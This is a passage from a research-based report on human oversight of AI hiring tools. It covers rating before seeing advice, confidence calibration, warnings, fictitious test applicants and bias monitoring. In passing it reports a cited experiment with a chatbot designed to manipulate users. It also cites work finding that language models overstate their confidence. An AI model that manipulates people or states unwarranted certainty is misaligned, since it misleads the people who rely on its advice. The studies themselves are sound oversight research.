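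Some recruiters already use AI advice on request. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. They decide for each job whether to consult the AI's recommendations, often based on the job's industry and apparent difficulty. A recruiter who decides this before looking at any applicants can't use the advice only for those they are unsure about.

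Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to its answer by about 42%, after allowing for whether the AI and the person were right. This would protect a recruiter whose confidence was justified, but the Monash recruiters predicted outcomes less accurately than the AI.

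### Written reasons, counterarguments and several options

Requiring people to write something doesn't guarantee that they will think about it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people who were planning a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A well-timed warning cut the share of manipulative suggestions they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to type a reply to the warning, the result was not detectably better than with no warning. Each group had only 30 people. The experiment tested manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show how either version would affect false overrides.

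Studies of other tasks have had better results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved overall accuracy, even if people also rejected more correct advice. For AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) favours asking people to analyse the argument in the AI's output, which reduced overreliance without adding mental load. However, *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found forcing steps made automation bias worse.

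Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Showing the full explanation seems better for tasks like these, where people can check it against the problem.

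A step can also make people read the AI's reasons without making them test them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants recorded their own prediction, read the advice of one or several AIs, and had to select the features each AI had highlighted before they could continue. If the AI had highlighted "SQL", a recruiter could pass a similar check by selecting it without opening the CV to verify it.

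*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing steps in general, including all these designs, still center on the AI's answer. It proposes that the system help people weigh several hypotheses instead. For the engineer, the screen might show the evidence for and against an interview and leave the recruiter to decide. This would suit a job with listed requirements, but nobody seems to have tested it on recruiters.

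The nearest evidence comes from emergency work. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Biased AI advice led them to treat callers differently by race and religion when it recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. The experiment measured differences between groups of callers, so it doesn't show how often people caught individual errors. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on time-critical medical care, adding a recommendation to an AI summary of the patient's data didn't significantly change decisions. Many participants had already made up their minds before it appeared.

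Splitting AI advice into parts may also leave people no better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice given either as one answer or in parts based on different types of data. The designs changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

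### What twenty seconds per applicant costs

Adding 20 seconds of review for each of 600 applicants would take 3 hours and 20 minutes per vacancy. A 30-second delay would add five hours. For a recruiter with ten such vacancies, the 20-second review would take more than 33 hours, most of a working week.

Even that underestimates the time needed to rate first, because twenty seconds is barely enough to enter a score and a reason. The participants in Cecil's first two experiments had 45 seconds per CV and, without advice, still misjudged about a third of them. At that pace, 600 first ratings would take seven and a half hours, and the AI would save the recruiter no reading. *Better Together* (2025), which describes two recruitment experiments, treats shortcuts as unavoidable once a recruiter has thousands of applications. If an employer required first ratings at this stage, recruiters would probably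 rush them.

For the 150 applicants above the cutoff, the extra twenty seconds add up to 50 minutes, which most employers could spare. It is less clear whether the step would help. Of the recommendations for these applicants, 20 are faulty and 130 are sound. If the step raised the catch rate by 16 percentage points and false overrides by 5, as it did in the meal experiment, the recruiter would screen out about three more unsuitable people but also turn away six or seven more suitable ones. The step would not help the 40 suitable people below the cutoff.

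Rating candidates before seeing the AI's advice fits best at the interview stage. With eight candidates, even ten minutes of added review each takes only 80 minutes, and an interviewer who has just spent an hour with someone can score them without extra reading. The interviewer should enter that score before opening the AI's, and the system should keep both. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that recording a first choice shows how often a recommendation changes someone's mind, which is impossible to tell when people see the advice first and agree with it.

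## Confidence displays, warnings and training on errors

Rating first takes the same time for every applicant, because the recruiter doesn't know which recommendations are doubtful. A confidence display is meant to show this, so that the recruiter can spend longer on "reject, 60% certain" than on "reject, 95% certain". It helps only if the figures are accurate and the recruiter acts on them.

### What calibration means

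A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the recommendations it marks as 80% certain should be right. A recruiter's trust is calibrated if the recruiter relies on the advice as much as its accuracy justifies. A recruiter who believes inflated confidence figures will trust the system too much, and even accurate figures don't help if the recruiter ignores them.

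Suppose a system marks 100 recommendations 90% certain, but only 75 of them are right.

| | If the label were accurate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 90 | 75 |
| Faulty recommendations | 10 | 25 |
| Value of following all 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Value of checking all 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Break-even c/f | 9 | 3 |

The two value rows use Dell'Acqua's model with a checking cost of 0.2. A recruiter who believes the 90% label will follow all 100 recommendations and miss 25 errors, 15 more than the label implies. A recruiter who knew the AI was 75% accurate would check every file. The label also misleads recruiters whose checks are imperfect. A recruiter who catches 40% of faulty advice and overrides 10% of sound advice should accept every recommendation from an AI that is 90% accurate, but checking this one would raise accuracy from 75% to 77.5%.

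To measure calibration, an analyst sorts recommendations into bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger bands more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of recommendations in band b and N is the total. If the system above also made 100 recommendations marked 60% certain and got 60 of them right, the gaps would be 15 points and zero, and the calibration error would be 7.5 points. A system that marked everything 75% certain and was right 75% of the time would have no calibration error, but its figures wouldn't help the recruiter decide which files to check.

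Calibration can also hold overall and fail for one occupation:

| Recommendations marked 80% certain | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software jobs | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Nursing jobs | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

These labels would mislead a recruiter who hires only nurses, because recommendations labelled 80% certain are right only half the time for nursing jobs. The labels can also overstate accuracy for a group of applicants, such as people with foreign degrees. An employer can find this out only by measuring each group separately, which takes a fair number of cases. Even if an 80% label were perfectly accurate, a sample of 50 nursing recommendations could by chance be right anywhere from about 69% to 91% of the time. The employer also needs to know which recommendations were right. Without job outcomes for rejected applicants, the best substitute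 is probably to have experienced reviewers judge a random sample against the stated criteria, without seeing the advice.

### Percentages, labels, known weaknesses and silence

Percentages carry the most information, but In-Mind warns that people often struggle to use them and suggests "low", "medium" and "high" instead. Labels lose little useful information if their boundaries match the decisions people have to make. In Dell'Acqua's model with a checking cost of 0.2, the recruiter only needs to know whether confidence is above or below 80%. If "high" started at 60%, it would cover both advice worth following and advice worth checking.

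In-Mind also proposes that systems state their strengths and weaknesses. A note such as "often misses database skills listed under product names" would have pointed the recruiter to the backend engineer's PostgreSQL line, whereas "70% certain" would only have suggested that something might be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than generic explanations did. However, a vendor can list only the weaknesses it has found.

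A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is below a threshold. Cecil's results for HR employees give a rough idea of where that threshold might be. The employees were right 68% of the time without advice, 71% with sound advice and 56% with faulty advice. If the advice is right with probability p, showing it gives an accuracy of 71% × p + 56% × (1 − p), which is above 68% only when p is above 80%. When the advice is right 60% of the time, people would do better without it, at 68% instead of 65%.

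That estimate optimistically assumes that people do as well on CVs that are hard for the AI as on other CVs. A threshold also doesn't catch errors the system makes with high confidence. All 25 faulty recommendations in the first table would pass a threshold of 80%.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

There is more consistent evidence that showing a model's confidence helps people trust it appropriately than that it improves their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance but was not enough to improve their decisions. The 2025 paper tests a calibrated model with an added layer based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by treating a 95% chance as less certain than it is. People made better decisions with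 this layer.

The same paper cites a 2022 study in which people became more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. This is plausible where people give good advice too little weight, as they often do. But inflated confidence would also make recruiters more willing to accept faulty advice, and they would have no way to tell when it was inflated too much.

Results from other fields are mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which showing the AI's confidence led to more accurate diagnoses. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, but the quality of the explanation made a substantial difference.

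Telling people a system's overall accuracy may not get them to use it well either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time, but answered only 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing its answers. Explanations then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five without making their answers more accurate.

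Hiring tools built on language models can state their confidence in words, but they may overstate it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as established that these models tend to be overconfident, making firm statements where the evidence calls for a hedge or no answer. It tests them with short stories, each followed by a yes-or-no question. If the story doesn't settle the answer, the model should write "might", decline to answer or give a low certainty score. An employer could test a hiring tool in the same way by giving it a CV that mentions "database work" but no query language, then asking whether the applicant knows SQL. A confident yes or no would suggest that the tool is overconfident.

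People tend to believe AI statements that sound confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports this problem in several languages and points to training as one cause, since it rewards the certain-sounding answers that people prefer. Reliable hedging can help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which it improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. In CV summaries, it would probably be best to attach the doubt to a particular claim, such as how long the candidate held a job. *U-Lens* (2026) explores this kind of support by helping users find and assess the uncertain parts of long answers.

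### Kupfer's test of warnings

A written warning that the system makes mistakes is much easier to add than a calibrated display. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such a warning in a hiring task with 93 participants. Of these, 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and ten participants had some HR experience. Each participant chose five of ten applicants to head a marketing department, then five of another ten to manage a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each task.

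A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in its ratings in each task. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The errors weren't visible on the overview page, so to find them participants had to open the applicants' profiles, which linked to detailed pages about education, abilities and personality and to a transcript of a chat with a chatbot.

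One group got only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
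|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, task 1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, task 2 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), task 1 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), task 2 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages visited in the first task, but did not significantly improve the choices in either task. In the second task, the only significant increases were in the use of the chatbot transcripts, where the errors could not be found. The paper reports that the warned group tended to check more on every measure, but by its own figures this group spent less time on the main profiles in both tasks (121 seconds against 234 in the first, and 244 against 285 in the second).

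The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Even the group with basic instructions chose fewer than one unsuitable applicant per task on average, which left little room to improve. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 in the two tasks, but they may have been more careful to begin with. If the first correlation is causal, opening seven extra pages would add about a quarter of a suitable applicant. The observed gain in the first task was 0.29, too small to confirm with about 30 people per group, and there was no gain in the second.

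The warned group also rated its own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic instructions did. If a warning makes recruiters more confident in their choices without improving those choices, later mistakes could be harder to correct.

The responsibility reminder made participants feel more responsible but did not significantly change how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them, so the reminder added little.

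The researchers also varied the display, showing half of the participants one overall match percentage for each applicant and the other half separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose about equally well, with 4.17 and 4.28 suitable applicants in the first task and 4.26 and 4.43 in the second. Participants with the overall score spent 106 seconds on the overview in the first task, against 181 for the others. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding overall scores, but this result offers little support for that advice, at least where recruiters can open the full profiles.

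### Why experiencing an error may work better

People who are only warned that a system can fail have to imagine how it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failures. In the experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them heard during training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults.

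When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. For the second fault the aid missed, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned more from the first failure than from the warning.

However, experiencing missed alarms taught the students to watch for missed alarms but not to question the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't seem to make them monitor the system more when no alarm sounded. Similarly, recruiters who train on unsuitable applicants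 the AI advanced may get no better at spotting suitable ones it rejected.

A larger experiment with the same simulation supports training on false advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, warned all 88 participants to check every diagnosis. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 people who had seen no earlier failure followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had received a false diagnosis at the start. The number of correct diagnoses in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

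Even so, experience doesn't remove the problem. Of the 11 people who followed the false diagnosis, five had opened all the information needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. An employer that counted opened pages would have rated them as careful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training and instructions can't prevent it. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, because training reduced the errors but some people still made them.

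### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports give screeners regular experience of rare threats by planting artificial ones. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. At the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the target was to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener who reports a threat learns immediately whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also appears when a screener misses a planted image.

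Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images raised the odds of catching a tester by nearly half. The scores therefore measure a real skill, but the study had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show whether planting them improves detection.

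Laboratory experiments have tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones, with mixed results. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Mixing 50 planted Ts, with feedback, into 250 ordinary displays helped people find more of the ordinary Ts without significantly increasing false alarms. But when people had to look for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, people did not get better at finding the other. A further experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and not through the feedback alone.

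Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes a less successful attempt. They planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image, at the same total workload. With targets resembling tumours, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. If recruiters responded the same way, they would override both faulty and sound advice more often.

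### Planting errors in recruitment

An employer could adapt the airport method by adding fictitious applicants to the files recruiters review. Each CV would be written to meet or miss the job's stated criteria, so the employer knows the right answer, and some of the accompanying recommendations would be faulty. The errors should cover the ways the tool fails in practice, such as missing a skill listed under a product name, failing to recognise a foreign degree, or giving a high score to a CV that just repeats the advert. The letter experiment suggests that recruiters won't get better at catching kinds of error they never see.

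Half of the fictitious applicants should come with sound advice. Otherwise recruiters could learn to override the advice whenever they suspect an applicant is fictitious, and the employer could measure how often they catch faulty advice but not how often they wrongly override sound advice. After each decision, the screen would show that the applicant was fictitious and whether the advice was sound, and highlight the lines in the CV that show why. It should report wrong overrides as prominently as missed errors. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

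Suppose a recruiter reads 400 files a month and the employer adds 20 fictitious ones, ten of them with faulty advice. At five minutes each, the added files would take an hour and forty minutes. If one real recommendation in 45 is faulty, the recruiter would already meet about nine errors a month, so the ten planted errors would roughly double that number. Ten recruiters would make 100 decisions on planted errors each month, enough to estimate the share they catch as a group to within about ten percentage points. A single recruiter would need ten months to make that many, so the monthly results are better suited to judging the tool and the training than to judging individuals.

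The main safeguard is to plant false scores only on fictitious applicants, because a recruiter who missed one on a real applicant could reject that person. Fictitious applicants also need a hidden marker that keeps them out of rankings, cutoffs, interview quotas and the data used to train the system. Unlike baggage screeners, recruiters compare cases with each other, so an outstanding fictitious applicant could make the next real one look weak. Recruiters should therefore judge each file against fixed criteria and look again at any real applicant rejected in comparison with a fictitious one before the system sends a rejection.

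The fictitious files must also be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners judged that 34% of planted images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A recruiter who looks up a fictitious applicant on LinkedIn will not find them. The employer should tell recruiters that planted files exist, as airports tell screeners about planted images, and check whether colleagues can tell the planted files from real ones.

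Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming errors into hiring systems and pointing them out when people overlook them, but their experiment didn't test this. Bahner's and Reichenbach's participants were engineering students running a spacecraft simulation, and the planting experiments used letters and artificial tumours, so these studies don't show how much recruiters would benefit. An employer could find out by randomly assigning half of its recruiters to a written warning and the other half to a month of files with planted errors, then comparing how often each group catches faulty recommendations and how often it wrongly overrides correct ones for new fictitious applicants. The new files should include some kinds of error that the earlier ones didn't, to show whether recruiters had learned to check more carefully or only to recognise errors they had already seen.

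## Bias that shows only across many applicants

Planted errors can teach recruiters to recognise a fault in a file, but some unfair advice can't be detected from a single file. Suppose a tool scores people from one group half a point lower than equally good people from another. A score of 5.8 that should have been 6.3 looks like ordinary noise, since the scores for ten copies of one CV on Talenteria differed by more than that. But with a cutoff at 6, some applicants from the lower-scored group would miss out on an interview because of the bias. To notice this, someone has to compare the groups' selection rates, the share of each group that the tool advances.

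### How many applicants it takes to see a pattern

Suppose a tool advances 30% of the applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (difference in rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall share of applicants advanced, 25%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. Analysts usually start to doubt that chance explains the difference between the groups when z passes about 2.

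| Applicants per group | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | z | How often chance gives a gap this wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.7 | About half the time |
| 500 | 150 | 100 | 3.7 | About once in 4,000 |

A recruiter who has read 40 files is in the first row of the table and would have no good reason to suspect the tool, even with a tally by group. Most recruiters keep no tally, and they read the files over several weeks, mixed in with files for other vacancies.

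A common quick check is to divide the lower selection rate by the higher one. US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 67% in both rows, but only the second row is good evidence of a difference. If a tool advanced a quarter of each group on average, the ratio would fall below 80% by chance about two times in three with 20 applicants per group, but only about one time in 25 with 500.

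The way a report presents the numbers also affects how biased the decisions look. Group B makes up 40% of the 250 people advanced and 53% of the 750 rejected, so the same decisions look much more lopsided in a list of interviewees than in a list of rejections. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgments shift this way because they overlook figures that they aren't shown but could work out. A report should therefore give the numbers advanced and rejected for each group.

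### Unfair advice and inaccurate advice

Even a gap that chance can't explain doesn't prove the tool is unfair. If 150 people in group A and 100 in group B meet the job's criteria, and the tool advances exactly those people, all of its advice is sound. The tool then meets one definition of fairness, treating equally qualified people alike, but not another, equal selection rates.

A tool can discriminate even when each of its recommendations is defensible on its own. Suppose 400 applicants are equally qualified and the employer can interview 200. If the tool always breaks ties in favour of group A, it discriminates against group B. A recruiter who checks one file at a time will find no error, because every applicant selected is as qualified as those rejected.

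Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to both problems. But someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well people detect unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the practical question of whether an employer's overseer must accept the vendor's idea of fairness. A recruiter can't settle that while reading a CV, so the employer should settle it before anyone uses the tool.

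### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people choose between equally qualified candidates when the AI is biased towards one race. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three people to interview.

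The researchers made four of the five candidates as equal as they could. They had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each of 16 jobs, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They assigned two of these to White candidates and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled race, and all the candidates were men. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore picked three candidates, two from one racial group and one from the other.

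The first round had no AI. In the others, participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, mildly biased or severely biased, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the mild bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured White candidates. They copied those rates for some participants and reversed them for others.

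After exclusions, including some rounds with a programming error, 1,526 rounds remained. The table shows how often participants picked two White candidates and one other:

| AI's recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Mildly favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mildly favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
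| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI advice, participants chose between the groups about evenly, and neutral advice made no significant difference. With biased advice, their choices moved strongly towards whichever group the AI favoured. Most of these shifts were significant, but three comparisons involving mild bias were not.

We can convert these figures into selection rates. For the high-paid jobs, participants without AI picked about 75% of each group. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, participants picked 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, who were equally qualified. With mild bias, the rates were 87.5% and 62.5%.

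Participants slightly resisted severe bias, but when the bias was mild, the rates at which they chose candidates did not differ detectably from the AI's. They had little opportunity to notice mild bias, because each saw only one such shortlist. A recruiter would have to tally about 20 shortlists to distinguish a 75–25 split from chance.

Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-paid jobs and other candidates for low-paid jobs, moved this group's choices by only 4% on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction moved them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias more easily when it matches a familiar stereotype. This result was exploratory, but it is a reason not to rely on recruiters to recognise whatever bias a new tool has.

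### What the implicit association test changed

About half of the participants took an implicit association test before picking candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people press keys to sort words and pictures. It measures whether they respond faster when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training.

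Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-paid jobs, by about 13%. The order of the tasks significantly affected how choices differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant.

That figure also averages over all the rounds, including those with no AI and those with neutral advice. It suggests that the test made people's choices less stereotyped, but doesn't show that it made them better at resisting a biased AI. In rounds where the AI favoured Black candidates for high-paid jobs, the same shift would have brought people closer to its advice. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. A five-minute test is short enough to try, but an employer shouldn't count on it to correct a biased tool.

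The equal qualifications mean that merit can't explain why participants favoured one group. But they also meant participants could follow the AI and still choose a reasonable candidate, and people might resist more if the AI preferred a clearly weaker one. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

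Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, studied 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had spent five minutes doing sums and had played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

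Some of the professionals worked without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a discriminatory one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. In the hiring task, the discriminatory model was 91% accurate and the fair one 85%, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper. The team did not test the models on separate data, so both figures may be too high. Even so, an overseer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the discriminatory model.

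The instructions stated which kind of model each participant had and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those users followed their model as often as others followed the fair one, and afterwards the two groups rated their models as equally fair. Participants' reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how much they had followed it.

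Neither group followed the AI closely. Even when the grades differed widely, participants picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Although these professionals gave the AI too little weight, its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the discriminatory model shifted choices towards men and made participants less likely to choose Italians. Among male participants, the discriminatory model changed a preference for women into a preference for men.

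The fair model did not remove people's own biases. Participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without AI. Overrides can therefore introduce a bias that the tool doesn't have. The researchers found this by analysing more than 11,000 choices made with AI, and no participant could have seen it in their own 12 choices.

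The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests and instructions ahead of their own view of fairness. One said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They thought they judged soft qualities and individual circumstances better than the AI did, but wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Because they were volunteers from a much larger group, their answers help explain the result but don't show how common each view is. The answers suggest that some recruiters would follow a recommendation they had noticed was biased if they thought doing so served the company.

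### What recruiters at Jobindex did

The best evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the AI listed 100 people from the CV database. Recruiters could open this list or skip it, and in either case could then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

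The researchers divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected, counting everyone whose CV was searchable at the time. A ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate, and 0.71 means the process picked 71 women for every 100 men from groups of equal size.

| Stage | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| *Jobs where recruiters opened the AI's list (37,070)* | |
| AI's top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.71 |
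| People the recruiter contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People the recruiter contacted after searching manually | 0.88 |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |
| *Jobs where recruiters skipped the list (21,695)* | |
| Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.81 |

Recruiters corrected part of the AI's imbalance when they chose from its list, and they came closer to parity in their own searches. The overall figure of 0.85 is closer to the figure for manual searches than to the figure for the AI's list, which implies that most contacts came from manual searches. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, women would have fared considerably worse.

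The paper concludes that people and AI together produced the fairest results, but the evidence for this is weaker. Because recruiters chose when to open the list, the two sets of jobs may differ in ways that affect the ratio. The ratio among contacted candidates was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executives, so a different mix of jobs could explain some or all of the gap between 0.85 and 0.81. Comparing the first three rows of the table is safer because they cover the same jobs.

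The searches recruiters ran after seeing the AI's list came closer to gender parity than those of recruiters who had skipped it. The researchers suggest that seeing the list influenced the later searches. A simpler explanation may be that recruiters had already contacted a disproportionate number of men from the list, so more of the suitable people left to find would have been women.

It is also unclear how recruiters improved the balance without seeing anyone's gender. The ratio rose from 0.65 among the people they viewed on the AI's list to 0.74 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 among those they contacted. The paper's explanation is closer scrutiny. Recruiters may have guessed gender from other details, or careful reading may have revealed qualified women whom the AI had ranked too low. The data can't show which explanation is correct, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually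 hired.

### Why the experiments and Jobindex differ

Wilson's participants reproduced nearly all of the AI's bias, while Jobindex's recruiters reduced it. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Wilson's participants had to choose among equally qualified people, so the recommendation was a natural tiebreaker. Jobindex's recruiters chose about 23 people from a list of 100 and the whole CV database, and could look for anyone the AI had missed. They were also professionals doing their usual work, and the bias in their study concerned gender rather than race.

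In all three studies, the AI's bias carried over into people's decisions, and people reduced it only partly or not at all. Even at Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list were less balanced than those they contacted from their own searches for the same jobs.

An employer that uses a cutoff should expect less correction than Jobindex got. Its recruiters open only the files the tool has advanced, so they have nothing like the manual search. If the tool advances 150 people from group A and 100 from group B, recruiters can even out the numbers only by turning away people from group A, because they never see the group B applicants the tool screened out.

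### Monitoring advice and overrides by group

Someone other than the individual recruiter, such as an HR analyst, therefore needs to review the decisions as a group, because one recruiter sees too few cases and may be the source of the bias. The data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions (EDPS, 2025) likewise lists audits after decisions as one stage of human oversight and warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

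The analyst needs the AI's recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's group for every application, including those the tool rejected automatically. Final selection rates alone are not enough. Consider two employers with 500 applicants in each group:

| | Employer 1, group A | Employer 1, group B | Employer 2, group A | Employer 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 150 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
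| Recruiters then reject | 0 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Recruiters restore from the AI's rejections | 0 | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| Finally advanced | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

Both employers end up with rates of 30% and 20%. At the first, the tool creates the gap and recruiters don't correct it. At the second, the tool advances both groups equally, but recruiters' overrides create the gap. Retraining the tool would not help the second employer, which needs to find out why recruiters reject so many applicants from group B. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers review overrides for bias and ask recruiters to explain them.

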